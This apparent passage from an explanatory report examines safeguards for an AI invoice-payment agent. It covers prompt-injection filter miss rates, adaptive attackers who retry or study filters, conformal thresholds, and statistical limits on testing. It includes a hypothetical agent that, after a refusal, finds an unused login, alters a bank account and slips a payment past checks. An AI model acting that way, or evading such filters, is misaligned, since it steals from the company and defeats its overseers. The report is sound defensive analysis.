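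Anthropic has published enough pairs of rates to calculate conditional miss rates for several models and settings. The rates in the table are per attempt and are for models that reason in writing before they act, except for Opus 4.5, where that setting isn't specified.

| Model and test | Without safeguards | With safeguards | Conditional miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, browser, old safeguards | 8.0% | 7.6% | 95% |
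| Opus 4.5, browser, improved safeguards | 8.0% | 1.4% | 18% |
| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 2.09% | 30% |
| Opus 4.8, computer use | 7.14% | 5.11% | 72% |
| Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% | 20% |
| Sonnet 5, coding, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 15.76% | 81% |

The old safeguards for Opus 4.5 stopped only about one in 20 of the attacks that would have worked, and the improved ones stopped more than four in five. Anthropic still described a success rate of about 1% as "meaningful risk". The two browser tests used different attacks, so the table doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was easier to attack than Opus 4.5. The 2% may also be too favorable because, as Anthropic noted, testers had developed those attacks against the earlier Opus 4.7.

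A more resistant model can gain less from safeguards than a less resistant one. Without safeguards, the stronger coding attacker succeeded almost five times as often against Opus 5 as against Sonnet 5. With safeguards, the two rates were nearly the same. The attacks good enough to beat Sonnet 5 may also have been the ones the safeguards tended to miss. Alternatively, the safeguards may have been worse on Sonnet 5. They are probes, small detectors trained on a model's internal activity, and may not work equally well on every model.

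Safeguards usually help less against an attacker who can retry. In the test of Opus 5, they cut the success rate per attempt to a fifth, but the attacker still broke all 40 scenarios within 200 attempts. At a success rate of 18% per attempt, 200 failures in a row are practically impossible. With Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface, safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%, according to VentureBeat. In a similar test of Opus 4.8, the rate rose from 50.0% to 57.1% with safeguards, but Anthropic found no statistically significant change. The rise came from a single scenario, in which none of 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards and one succeeded with them.

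If a filter misses the same fraction m of otherwise successful attacks for every goal, and any one attempt rarely succeeds, an attacker needs roughly 1/m times as many attempts to achieve the same result. Against a filter that stops 80% of these attacks, the attacker therefore needs about five times as many attempts. In the earlier forecast for the invoice agent, an attacker achieved 84% of the goals within 1,000 attempts. With this filter, 1,000 attempts would achieve about as much as 200 without it, and the share would fall to about 70%. The filter would be much more useful against an intruder in a supplier's mailbox, who can make only a few attempts before the supplier notices.

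Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 also describes auto mode, which combines probes that inspect incoming data with a separate classifier that blocks dangerous outgoing tool calls, "so that the two layers fail independently". On the browser test, auto mode cut the success rate for Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one success in about 1,290 attempts. Checking at two points is a good way to reduce shared failures, but the card doesn't report each layer's miss rate on the same attacks, so readers can't tell whether the failures are independent. Against the invoice agent, a false bill could get past both layers because it contains no suspicious commands and leads to a payment that looks like any other.

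Safeguards can also interfere with one another. Anthropic reported a browser test of Claude Fable 5.1 without its injection safeguards. The model's cybersecurity and biology filters sent about 16% of attempts to older models, and those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. The filters may have picked out the more dangerous attacks, which could explain some of that share, but a company that adds or changes a filter should still rerun its tests on the whole system.

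A buyer also has to check which of the published rates applies. VentureBeat pointed out that the 0.5% rate for Opus 4.8 covers Anthropic's own browser products, and that customers who connect their own software to the model don't get the safeguards in those products. If the invoice company builds its agent that way, it should start from the rates without safeguards.

### Attackers who adapt to the safeguard

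Tests with known attacks can make a safeguard look far better than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. They adapted automated attacks to each defense, with plenty of computing power for the attackers, and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. Nasr and colleagues still considered detectors a "useful—but limited" component of a broader defense, because detectors are easy to deploy and stop some unsophisticated attacks.

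A conditional miss rate therefore depends on both the filter and the particular attacker. The company should expect its filter to miss more once forgers have had time to study it, especially if anyone can buy the filter.

### Setting a threshold from labeled cases

Most filters score how suspicious each email or action looks, and the company chooses the score above which the filter blocks it. A lower threshold stops more forgeries but also more genuine invoices. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of the company's 50,000 invoices a year, someone has to check 500 invoices. Developers face the same trade-off. With safeguards, Opus 4.8 did worse on the coding test than Opus 4.7 (2.09% against 0.43%), but Anthropic considered it a better compromise between robustness and false alarms.

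Conformal risk control is a method for choosing the threshold so that the average error stays below a target. The company collects n past cases and labels each one as a violation or not. For any threshold τ, let k(τ) be the number of violations among them that the filter would have let through. The company then picks the most permissive threshold for which

(k(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the target. With 999 labeled cases and a target of 1%, the filter may let through at most nine of the violations among them.

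The extra 1 in the numerator stands for the next, unlabeled case. The formula counts it as a violation that the filter lets through, which is the worst case. *CORA* (2026), which applies the method to an agent that operates a phone, explains why this works. If the next case is exchangeable with the labeled ones, meaning that every order of the n + 1 cases is equally likely, its expected error equals the expected average error over all n + 1 cases, and the formula keeps that average at or below α.

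The score can be inaccurate, but the method requires that errors have a maximum size, that a stricter threshold never increases the error, and that the strictest setting always meets the target (*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, 2026). A company can satisfy the last condition if it is willing to block everything. With n labeled cases, the lowest target the formula allows is 1/(n + 1), so a target of one error in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 cases.

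*Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds only on average over all the sets of labeled cases that someone might have collected. The company has just one set, and an unlucky set can lead to a threshold whose error rate is above the target. The guarantee also assumes that new cases resemble the labeled ones, which is no longer true when forgers change their methods.

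A further problem is that the target covers genuine and forged emails together. Suppose the company receives 500 forgeries a year along with its 50,000 genuine invoices. Forgeries are then just under 1% of all emails, so a filter that stops none of them still meets a 1% target. To avoid this, the company can calibrate on forged emails alone and set a target for the share that gets through.

### An average that hides the field under attack

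Averaging errors across the fields of a single tool call creates a similar problem. Suppose each call to a payment service has ten fields, and a forger changes only the account number in every call. The average error rate across fields is 10%, so the agent would meet a 10% target while sending every payment to the forger.

Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found this in practice in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*. They applied conformal risk control to GPT-4o-mini on InjecAgent, a set of prompt injection tests, with a 10% limit on the average violation rate across fields. The system stayed well below the limit, letting through violations in 2.9% of all fields. But it let through 100% of the attacked target fields, which specify where an action goes, such as a recipient or an account.

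If a type of field makes up a share p of all fields, a target of α for the average error rate allows an error rate of up to α/p for that type. Target fields were about 12% of the fields in the paper's main tests, so even an average error rate of 1% could allow errors in about 8% of target fields.

The remedy is to give each type of field its own threshold and target. When a field's score exceeds its threshold, the system replaces the value with a trusted one if it can, and otherwise blocks it or asks a person. The invoice agent could replace a suspicious account number with the one on the supplier list and leave the rest of the payment unchanged.

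Rahman and colleagues compared the two approaches on recorded runs of agents built on six models:

| | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, using trusted values |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 39.7% | 35.1% |
| One threshold for all fields | 6.0% | 35.0% |
| A threshold for each type of field | 0.0% | 25.2% |

The separate thresholds stopped every attack but also changed or blocked 30.6% of harmless fields. The runs were recordings, so the agents couldn't react to a blocked field. A live agent might complete more or fewer tasks.

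Some types of field are too rare to have their own threshold. No model had more than 22 labeled credential fields, such as passwords, which is too few to guarantee an error rate below about 4%. Credentials therefore share a threshold with targets and commands. The guarantee then covers the group's average error rate, which may again hide a higher rate for credentials.

The quality of the score determines how much legitimate work the system blocks. In one test, the researchers removed the attacker's exact wording from the text used to compute the score. The score then did worse than random guessing at picking out attacked fields. After recalibration, the system still kept violations in target fields to 0.06% or less, but it changed or blocked 84% of harmless fields, which would cancel most of the benefit of automating payments.

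The invoice company has a better option for the account number, because ordinary code can compare it with the supplier list and never let a wrong one through. Thresholds by type of field make more sense for values that legitimately come from the email, such as the amount or the description. As Rahman and colleagues state, these thresholds don't protect against an agent that chooses the wrong tool, skips a necessary step or does things in the wrong order.

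### A judge that reports its own uncertainty

Setting a threshold requires labeled examples, which are hard to get for a new kind of task. *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems* (Fleming, Kundu and Kompella, 2025) proposes letting a language model decide what an agent may do in such cases. The agent describes its task, and the judging model writes a policy that lists the tools and operations the task requires. The model also outputs a risk score for the task, which can be the highest risk score among the tools involved, and a score from 0 to 1 for its uncertainty about the policy.

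If a request's risk or uncertainty exceeds its threshold, the request goes to a person. Otherwise, the system issues a short-lived token for exactly the operations in the policy. In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to isolate a hacked database, which involves changing a firewall. The risk is 9.5 against a threshold of 8, and the uncertainty is 0.75 against a threshold of 0.6, so a security analyst has to approve the request. Another agent wants to count new sales leads and post the total. Its request has a risk of 3 and an uncertainty of 0.10, so the system issues the token automatically.

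This design adds a way to handle new tasks without blocking them all or giving the agent broad permissions in advance. A person also sees the requests that involve the most dangerous tools, even when the judge is confident.

A low uncertainty estimate doesn't guarantee that the judge is right. Fleming and colleagues report no experiments, and they leave to future work both the accuracy of the uncertainty estimates and the defense against prompt injection aimed at the judge. They suggest, among other methods, running the judge several times and measuring how much its answers differ. This can reveal a request that gets inconsistent answers. But if a forged request gets the same wrong answer on every run, the estimated uncertainty will be low.

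The risk scores have a different weakness for the invoice company. Fleming and colleagues assign a fixed score to each tool, so a $50 payment to a familiar supplier gets the same score as a $10,000 payment to a new one. Depending on the threshold, the risk score would send either all 200 daily payments to the finance manager for approval or none of them. Fleming and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings stop paying attention to them. The company would do better to base the score on the amount and the supplier, and to calculate it with ordinary code. It could also set the uncertainty threshold from labeled cases, since conformal risk control works even if the judge's 0.6 doesn't correspond to any real probability.

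### What safeguards catch that hard limits allow

Despite these weaknesses, safeguards are often the only practical defense against harmful uses of permitted actions. Suppose the company receives 2,000 consulting bills a year, and 40 of them are padded by an average of $1,500. A hard limit that sends every consulting bill to the finance manager would give the manager eight reviews per working day. A judging model that compares each bill with the project's records might flag 60% of the padded bills and 2% of the honest ones. The manager would review about 63 bills a year, or roughly one every four working days, and could recover up to $36,000 of the $60,000 in overcharges. The model would miss 16 padded bills, but without it the company would probably pay all 40.

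Safeguards can also catch accidental mistakes. A second model that reads the amount on each invoice may notice when the agent has misread a decimal point, but if both models have trouble with the same layout, they may make the same mistake.

A safeguard can also warn the company that an attack is under way, so the manager can block the forger before an attempt succeeds. Because a forger can return under a new address, the manager should look for what the flagged emails have in common, such as the account they list for payment.

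## Drawing conclusions from tests that found no failure

Before the company lets its agent pay suppliers unsupervised, it will probably test the whole system, including limits and safeguards, on past invoices with a dummy payment service. Suppose no payment goes wrong. Each run is then a clean trial, meaning a test run in which nobody observed a violation. A slightly faulty agent would often produce the same record as a perfect one, so the company has to work out how faulty its agent could still be.

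### The bound from clean trials

If the agent fails each trial independently with probability e, the chance that all of N trials are clean is (1 − e)^N. A high failure rate makes a long clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians rule out any rate that would produce the observed record less than 5% of the time. The largest rate they can't rule out solves

(1 − e)^N = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − e). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − e) is close to −e when e is small, the largest remaining rate is roughly 3/N, a shortcut called the rule of three.

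| Clean trials | Largest failure rate not ruled out at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 29,956 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

The first row comes from a common rule for supervising agents, under which a type of action no longer needs a person's approval after ten clean runs. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, criticize the rule because ten trials are too few to tell a perfect agent from one with a 25% failure rate. They admit that their own product, which checks an agent's commands before they run, still uses ten as its default.

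The 25.9% bound is the highest failure rate an agent could plausibly have and still produce this record. It is a more cautious figure than the chance that the next action will fail, which Taneja and Weber calculate as 1 in 12, or about 8.3%, for someone who considered every failure rate equally likely before the test.

An agent is likely to pass a test that allows no failures only if its true failure rate is far below the target. If the invoice agent's true failure rate is 1 in 20,000, half the rate the company planned for, it has only a 22% chance of completing 29,956 trials without a failure. For a 90% chance, its true rate would have to be about 1 in 284,000. The company may therefore prefer a longer test that allows a few failures.

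### Tests with a few failures

If x of N trials fail, the upper limit is the rate e at which x or fewer failures would occur 5% of the time:

Σ (from k = 0 to x) C(N, k) × e^k × (1 − e)^(N − k) = 0.05,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of N. This is the Clopper-Pearson bound, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1934. With no failures, only the term (1 − e)^N remains, which is the formula above. For low rates, the limit is about 4.7/N with one failure, 6.3/N with two and 7.8/N with three. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the company needs about 47,400 trials if one of them fails and about 63,000 if two do.

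The same method gives a lower limit, and leaving 2.5% on each side produces a two-sided 95% interval. In an experiment by Taneja and Weber, an agent attempted a forbidden type of action while installing 23 of 53 software add-ons, and their product stopped it all 23 times. The 95% interval for the long-run share it would stop is 85.2% to 100%. In an earlier version of the experiment, the product stopped all four such cases, which was compatible with a long-run share as low as 40%.

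An interval can also be inconclusive. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions, counts a promised error rate as kept if the whole interval is at or below it, broken if the whole interval is above it, and undetermined otherwise. Suppose the company applies this rule to its rate of 1 in 10,000 after 50,000 trials. The promise counts as kept if there were no failures and broken if there were 11 or more. With one to ten failures, the result is undetermined, so the company would need more trials.

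Before testing starts, the company should choose how many trials to run and how many failures to allow. If an agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes the 29,956-trial test ten times, it has a 40% chance of completing at least one test without a failure, and a company that reports only that result would be misleading itself. Testing many agents creates the same problem. Taneja and Weber calculate that an operator who approves 100 types of action this way should expect about five wrong approvals in the worst case, where every true rate is exactly at its limit.

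Repairing an agent after a failure is sensible, but the earlier trials are then evidence about a different agent. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that most models of software repair assume every fix works, but a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount. The only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

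### From one action to a whole period

A bound on the failure rate per action can make an agent seem much safer than it is. 598 clean trials rule out only failure rates above 0.5%. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 unsupervised actions would fail five times on average, with a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. Taneja and Weber advise operators who care about failures per quarter to start from a quarterly failure limit and work back to the number of trials they need.

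If the company wants to be 95% confident that the chance of any wrong payment during a period is at most 5%, it must show that the failure rate per task is below about 0.051 divided by the number of tasks in the period. This takes about 58 times as many clean trials as the period has tasks, or 2.9 million trials for a year of 50,000 invoices. The company's actual target, an average of five wrong payments a year, requires only 29,956.

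### Clean runs under human review

Many companies would rather collect evidence from real work than from a test. The finance manager approves each payment for a few months, and if nothing goes wrong, the agent then makes payments without approval. Taneja and Weber object that such a record partly measures the reviewer. If the manager has been stopping bad payments, the record shows how often the agent and the manager fail together, but the company needs to know how often the agent will fail without the manager. They know of no way to estimate that from the approval record alone.

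Suppose the agent proposes 3,000 payments, six of them wrong, and the manager stops all six. No wrong payment goes out, so a count of completed payments suggests a failure rate below 0.1%. If the company counts what the agent proposed, it finds six failures in 3,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.39%. The company should save each proposal before the manager decides, and count every correction as a failure. It also needs a second person to check a random sample of approved payments, because the manager will miss some errors.

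Taneja and Weber's product resets its count to zero whenever the reviewer rejects an action, so an agent can keep trying until it passes. At 95% confidence, a tolerance of 10% requires 29 clean approvals in a row. Even if the reviewer catches every failure, an agent that fails exactly 10% of the time will pass after about 202 reviews on average, and one that fails 15% of the time will pass after about 740. Keeping the full history and applying the Clopper-Pearson bound to all of it would avoid this problem. Taneja and Weber mention a similar change, but prefer for now to keep a rule that anyone can check by counting.

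Companies sometimes assume a success rate for the human reviewer instead of measuring it. *READY or Not* (2026), which proposes a way to decide whether an agent is ready for use, combines the success rate on cases the agent handles alone with an assumed success rate on cases it refers to a person. The 95% bound covers only the cases the agent handles alone. If the agent refers 40% of its cases and the assumed rate is five percentage points too high, the overall figure is two points too high, however many cases the test includes.

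### What counts as an independent trial

The formulas assume that each trial is a separate random sample of the work the agent will do later. Repeating a test on the same invoice samples the agent's random choices again, but it doesn't show how the agent handles other invoices.

*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) examines 456 recorded runs of a telephone company's customer service agent, four on each of 114 tasks. In all 456 runs, the agent obeyed a rule against making more than one tool call per message. If the runs were independent, the upper limit on the violation rate would be 0.66%. Huang instead treats each task as one observation, which raises the limit to 2.6%.

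Repeating a test is more informative when failures come from chance than when they come from the task itself. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) reports eight runs of a small coding agent on each of 128 tasks. The agent solved 10 tasks every time, never solved 83, and had mixed results on the other 35. An eighth run of a task therefore added little to what the testers had learned from the first seven.

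Suppose the invoice company runs 100 invoices 300 times each and gets 30,000 clean trials. This is strong evidence that the agent handles those 100 invoices well. But if the agent always misreads certain layouts, the test had only 100 chances to include one, and up to 3% of the company's invoices could have such a layout. Testing 30,000 different invoices would be far more informative. If those invoices come from 400 suppliers who each use one template, however, the trials may not be independent, because a misread layout affects every invoice from that supplier. A clean test of 400 templates can't rule out that the agent misreads 0.75% of templates like these.

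The trials must also resemble the work the agent will do later. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability in one environment doesn't predict its reliability in another. If the company tests its agent without the invoices that its old script couldn't process, it leaves out the cases in which the agent is most likely to fail.

A clean trial shows only that the agent committed none of the violations that the testers looked for. Of Huang's 456 runs, 225 passed the benchmark's own check of the task's outcome. A program that checked 19 written rules found at least one violation in 160 of those 225, although some of the rules depended on information that the agent didn't have. Even a rule that the agent never broke could fail to serve its purpose. One such rule required the agent to check a customer's data usage before selling more data. In one run, the agent checked twice, told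 the customer that there was plenty left, and then sold an extra gigabyte.

### How low a rate testing can show

Safety engineers reached the limits of this method decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just met this requirement would fail about once every 10 billion hours, so testing one copy until its first failure would take 1.14 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. A statistically convincing test would take even longer because it would need more than one failure.

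Butler and Finelli also examined models that predict reliability from the bugs found so far. In one program, the failure rate per input was 98% after engineers removed the first bug and 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and just finding the last one would take about 340,000 years, because the bugs that remain rarely cause failures.

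Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after a period without failures. If the observer begins with no opinion about the failure rate, and the program then runs for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but can test for only 1,000, essentially needs that confidence before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini considered whether other evidence, such as a developer's good record or a proof about the design, could justify it. They found that combining different kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough for the most demanding requirements.

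Neither paper sets a fixed limit on what tests can show. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) complain in a later note, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that people often credit them with one, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. The limit depends on how much testing is feasible for a given system. Butler and Finelli calculated that about 1.3 years of testing could show that a system meets even the aircraft standard, if it receives only one input a day and can process each test input in a tenth of a second.

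The invoice agent is closer to that slow system than to an autopilot, since it handles 200 invoices a day and can process many test invoices in parallel. Computing costs are unlikely to prevent a test of 29,956 invoices. Finding enough different invoices is a more serious problem. The company receives 50,000 a year, which is enough to support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Supporting a claim of less than one in a million would take about 3 million invoices, which the company would need 60 years to receive. The company could generate artificial invoices, but would then have to show that they are as difficult as real ones.

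Littlewood and Strigini add in a later note that once simulated tests become easy to run, the main doubts are about the test equipment and the program that checks the results. If the company's checker detects only 80% of wrong payments, 29,956 trials with no detected failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A trial without a failure shows only that the agent didn't fail that time. It would be more useful to know how likely it was to fail. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces a given bad output. For one exact output, testers can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the output to appear. They can therefore tell a query with a one in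 a million chance of a bad output from one with a one in a billion chance, although an ordinary test would probably find no failure with either.

The method uses the worst queries in a small test to predict the worst query in a much larger set. It first converts each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that, for many kinds of data, the logarithm of this share falls along a straight line at high scores:

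ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, where a is negative.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n queries should score about as high as the cutoff for the top 1/n of all queries, so they set S(ψ) to 1/n, solve for ψ, and convert it back into a probability. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore multiplies the negative logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor.

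Suppose the worst of 100 test invoices has a 10⁻⁸ chance of leading to a wrong payment, and the worst of 1,000 has a 10⁻⁶ chance. Testing ten times as many invoices multiplied the exponent by 0.75, from −8 to −6. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the worst of 10,000 invoices will have a 10⁻⁴·⁵ chance, or about 1 in 32,000. The worst of 100,000, the number the company receives in two years, will have a chance of about 1 in 2,400. To forecast the chance of at least one wrong payment, the company would also have to include the risks from all the other invoices.

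Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model without the usual safety training write 100,000 queries for each substance, then used small samples to predict how bad the worst query would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both before safety training. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time when extrapolating from 900 queries to 90,000, and 72% of the time across all the sample sizes they tried.

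The forecasts' average error across all sizes was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. The forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error, 34% of the time. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was too low 72% of the time.

In a second experiment, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, and varied the instructions that described the model's job. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average. The researchers point out that answers to such questions may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

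For the invoice company, the hardest part would be measuring the probabilities. A wrong payment can result from many different outputs over several tool calls, and a provider may not reveal token probabilities. The company could instead run each invoice many times and count the failures, but 500 runs will almost never produce a failure that has a one in a million chance of occurring. The forecast also assumes that later invoices come from the same distribution as the test invoices, and that the ten worst cases are already extreme enough to show the pattern. Jones and colleagues tested the forecast only up to about 1,000 times the original sample size, and didn't study what happens when the queries change or attackers adapt.

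### Splitting a task into stages

Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into more common steps. If an event requires six steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance once the previous step has happened, its probability is one in a million, but testers can measure each step with a few hundred runs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes one such method, multilevel splitting, which scores how close each sample is to the event, keeps the closest ones, makes new variations of them, and repeats. Huang warns that one such estimator guarantees only a lower limit on the failure probability, while a company needs an upper limit to approve an agent.

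In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit for tasks with several mandatory stages. They had in mind tests of dangerous abilities, in which evaluators start an agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each stage and record whether it gets through. If it never does, the result is a clean sheet, and the paper examines what this proves about an agent that can try B times.

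The answer depends on what the agent loses when it fails. Suppose the invoice agent, after a refusal, starts looking for a way around the company's restrictions. It would have to find an unused login, open the supplier list with it, change a bank account and get a payment past the checker. If every failure ends the session and erases everything, the agent needs four successes in a row. A run of k successes can start at any of B − k + 1 points within B attempts, and each such run has probability p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k, so the chance of completing the task is at most

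(B − k + 1) × p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k.

If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, for example by saving the login in a file, the k successes can occur anywhere among its B attempts. The first factor is then the number of ways to choose k attempts out of B, which is much larger. Checkpoints that save only some of the progress give values in between.

The next table applies the paper's formulas to four stages and 1,000 attempts. It shows how many clean tests the company needs to be 95% confident that the chance of completion is at most 1%.

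| What the agent keeps after a failure | Clean tests per stage | Clean tests in total |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 52 |
| The first two stages, once it has completed both | 63 | 252 |
| Every completed stage | about 1,070 | about 4,300 |

Without stages, it would take about 300,000 clean runs to show that 1,000 complete runs carry at most a 1% risk in total. Testing in stages therefore saves the most test runs when a task has several difficult steps and failure erases all progress. It saves none for a single-step failure such as a misread amount. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also prove that, when success is very unlikely, the most efficient test divides its trials equally among the stages that limit the agent and runs almost none on the others. The table also gives the company a reason to delete an agent's saved files and logins after each refusal.

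The paper applies its method to a published evaluation in which two older Gemini models each failed all ten tries at each of four stages. It sets a limit of 1% on the chance of completion, at 97.5% confidence. If failure erases all progress, the results support this limit for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted proof. If the agent keeps its progress, they support it for only ten attempts.

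All these figures rest on the untested assumption that the agent's success rate from a prepared state is at least as high as its chance of passing that stage in real use, whatever has happened before. A shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose the agent happens to adopt an approach that gets it through every stage in 1% of sessions, and always fails in the rest. Separate tests of two stages would each show a 1% success rate, and multiplying them would give 0.01%, but the true chance of passing both is 1%. The same error occurs when a company multiplies the miss rates of safeguards that fail on the same emails. The agent might also find a route that skips a stage. The paper cites earlier research in which estimates from stages could understate how often agents completed whole tasks.

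### Attackers who search for failures

Every bound so far relies on later inputs being random draws from the population the company tested, but a forger looks for inputs on which the agent fails. Suppose one in a million phrasings of an otherwise ordinary email always makes the agent pay the wrong account. A test with 29,956 random emails has a 97% chance of including none of these phrasings. A forger who tries out emails on the same model can find one before sending any to the company.

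The forecast by Jones and colleagues, which predicts the worst of n queries, covers only a forger who draws n phrasings at random from the tested distribution and keeps the best. Real attackers can do better by using each result to choose the next phrasing, as they did against most of the defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. The company's own testers can also search deliberately for failures, but Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare ever to occur in ordinary use and can miss common ones if the testers look in the wrong place.

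Huang's framework therefore does not allow results from ordinary tests to count as evidence about attacks, or the reverse, unless someone can justify a connection. The 29,956 clean invoices support an upper bound on the agent's spontaneous error rate. For forged emails, the company has to rely on its hard limits and on tests in which skilled attackers try to make the agent fail.

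## Setting and spending a risk budget

Most of the company's limits and safeguards check each payment separately. A forger who finds a kind of bill that passes them all can send 20 more like it, which may all pass for the same reason. A risk budget caps the total risk that a task, an agent or a group of agents may take on in a set period. Every risky action uses up some of the budget. When too little is left, the system refuses the next action or sends it to a person, even if it would have allowed the same action earlier in the period.

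### Tokens and lines of risk credit

In 2004, the Pentagon asked JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, to review how it protected secret documents. According to The Washington Times (2004), JASON found the rules so rigid that frustrated military personnel often bypassed them, for example by underclassifying documents so they could carry them between meetings. JASON wanted the system to judge the risk of each transaction. Showing someone a document once on a secure screen is less risky than handing over a paper copy, but the document's classification is the same in both cases.

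JASON suggested that people use tokens to get different kinds of access. *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security* (Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues, 2007) quotes JASON's example, in which one token equals the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance view one document on screen for one day. In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) explain that an organization would first measure risk, then cap it for each document, and then cap the total for everyone by limiting how many tokens it issued.

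Cheng and colleagues, from IBM and the US Department of Defense, objected that JASON had given no mathematical way to set a token's value. They defined the risk of granting access as

quantified risk = probability of damage × value of damage.

Suppose one in 200 payments to recently added bank accounts goes to a forger, and the company never recovers the money. A $10,000 payment to such an account then has an expected loss of $50.

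Fuzzy MLS, their system for deciding who may read secret information, replaces the choice between allowing and denying with several bands of risk. It allows requests below a soft boundary and denies those above a hard one. In between, it allows requests with precautions such as more detailed records, and it can charge the risk above the soft boundary to the user's line of risk credit. With a soft boundary of $20 and a hard boundary of $200, the $10,000 payment would go through and use $30 of credit. If something about the account raised the chance of forgery to one in 20, the risk would be $500 and the system would refuse the payment. The organization regularly compares what users achieved with the risk they ran, and adjusts their credit.

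The sum of all credit lines limits only the risk that the system charges for, although Cheng and colleagues state that the organization's total risk always stays below it. A $2,000 payment carries a risk of $10, which the system doesn't charge for, so an agent could make 1,000 of these payments and run up $10,000 of risk without using any credit. A budget for a fast agent should charge for small risks too.

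Few organizations adopted these ideas. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) suggests that ordinary permissions worked well enough for people. Most employees mean well, the fear of getting caught deters many of the others, and people can do only so much in an hour. Organizations could therefore give employees broad access without losing much. An agent works much faster than a person, doesn't fear punishment, and may do things that its permissions allow but a person would rarely do.

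This argument is plausible, but agents also lack the financial incentives that the early designs relied on. IBM's researchers expected rewards to make employees use their risk budgets wisely. For agents, ordinary code has to enforce the budget as a cap, and a person has to decide beforehand which tasks justify the risk. Agents are easier to monitor than employees, though, because their logs record every tool call, so a company can measure what they normally do.

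### From a tolerated loss to a refused payment

The company first chooses how much it can afford to lose and over what period. Suppose it allows $50,000 a day for payments to bank accounts that the finance manager added to the supplier list in the past month. These accounts are riskier than others because the manager may have accepted a forged notice. The agent makes perhaps two such payments on an ordinary day.

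A daily budget limits a sudden burst, but a patient thief could still take up to $1 million in 20 working days without exceeding it. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated an attacker who spread a campaign over three periods, and 72% of it got through because the budget was reset each time. The company could add a monthly budget of, say, $200,000.

The next step is to decide how much of the budget each action uses. Mohammadi uses the 95th percentile of the loss that remains after any recovery, an amount the loss exceeds only 5% of the time. In the simulation, agents recover 75% of a purchase's value on average, and the 95th percentile of the remaining loss is 52% of the value. If the company borrows this figure, a $10,000 payment uses $5,200 of the budget. Nine such payments use $46,800. The system refuses a tenth because it would bring the total to $52,000, which is over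 the $50,000 budget. The remaining $3,200 still allows one payment of up to about $6,150.

The $5,200 charge is about 100 times the $50 from the formula in Fuzzy MLS because it ignores that most payments are genuine. Multiplying by the chance of forgery suits limiting the average loss over many years, but charging for the loss if the payment goes wrong is better for a company that has to survive a single day of heavy losses.

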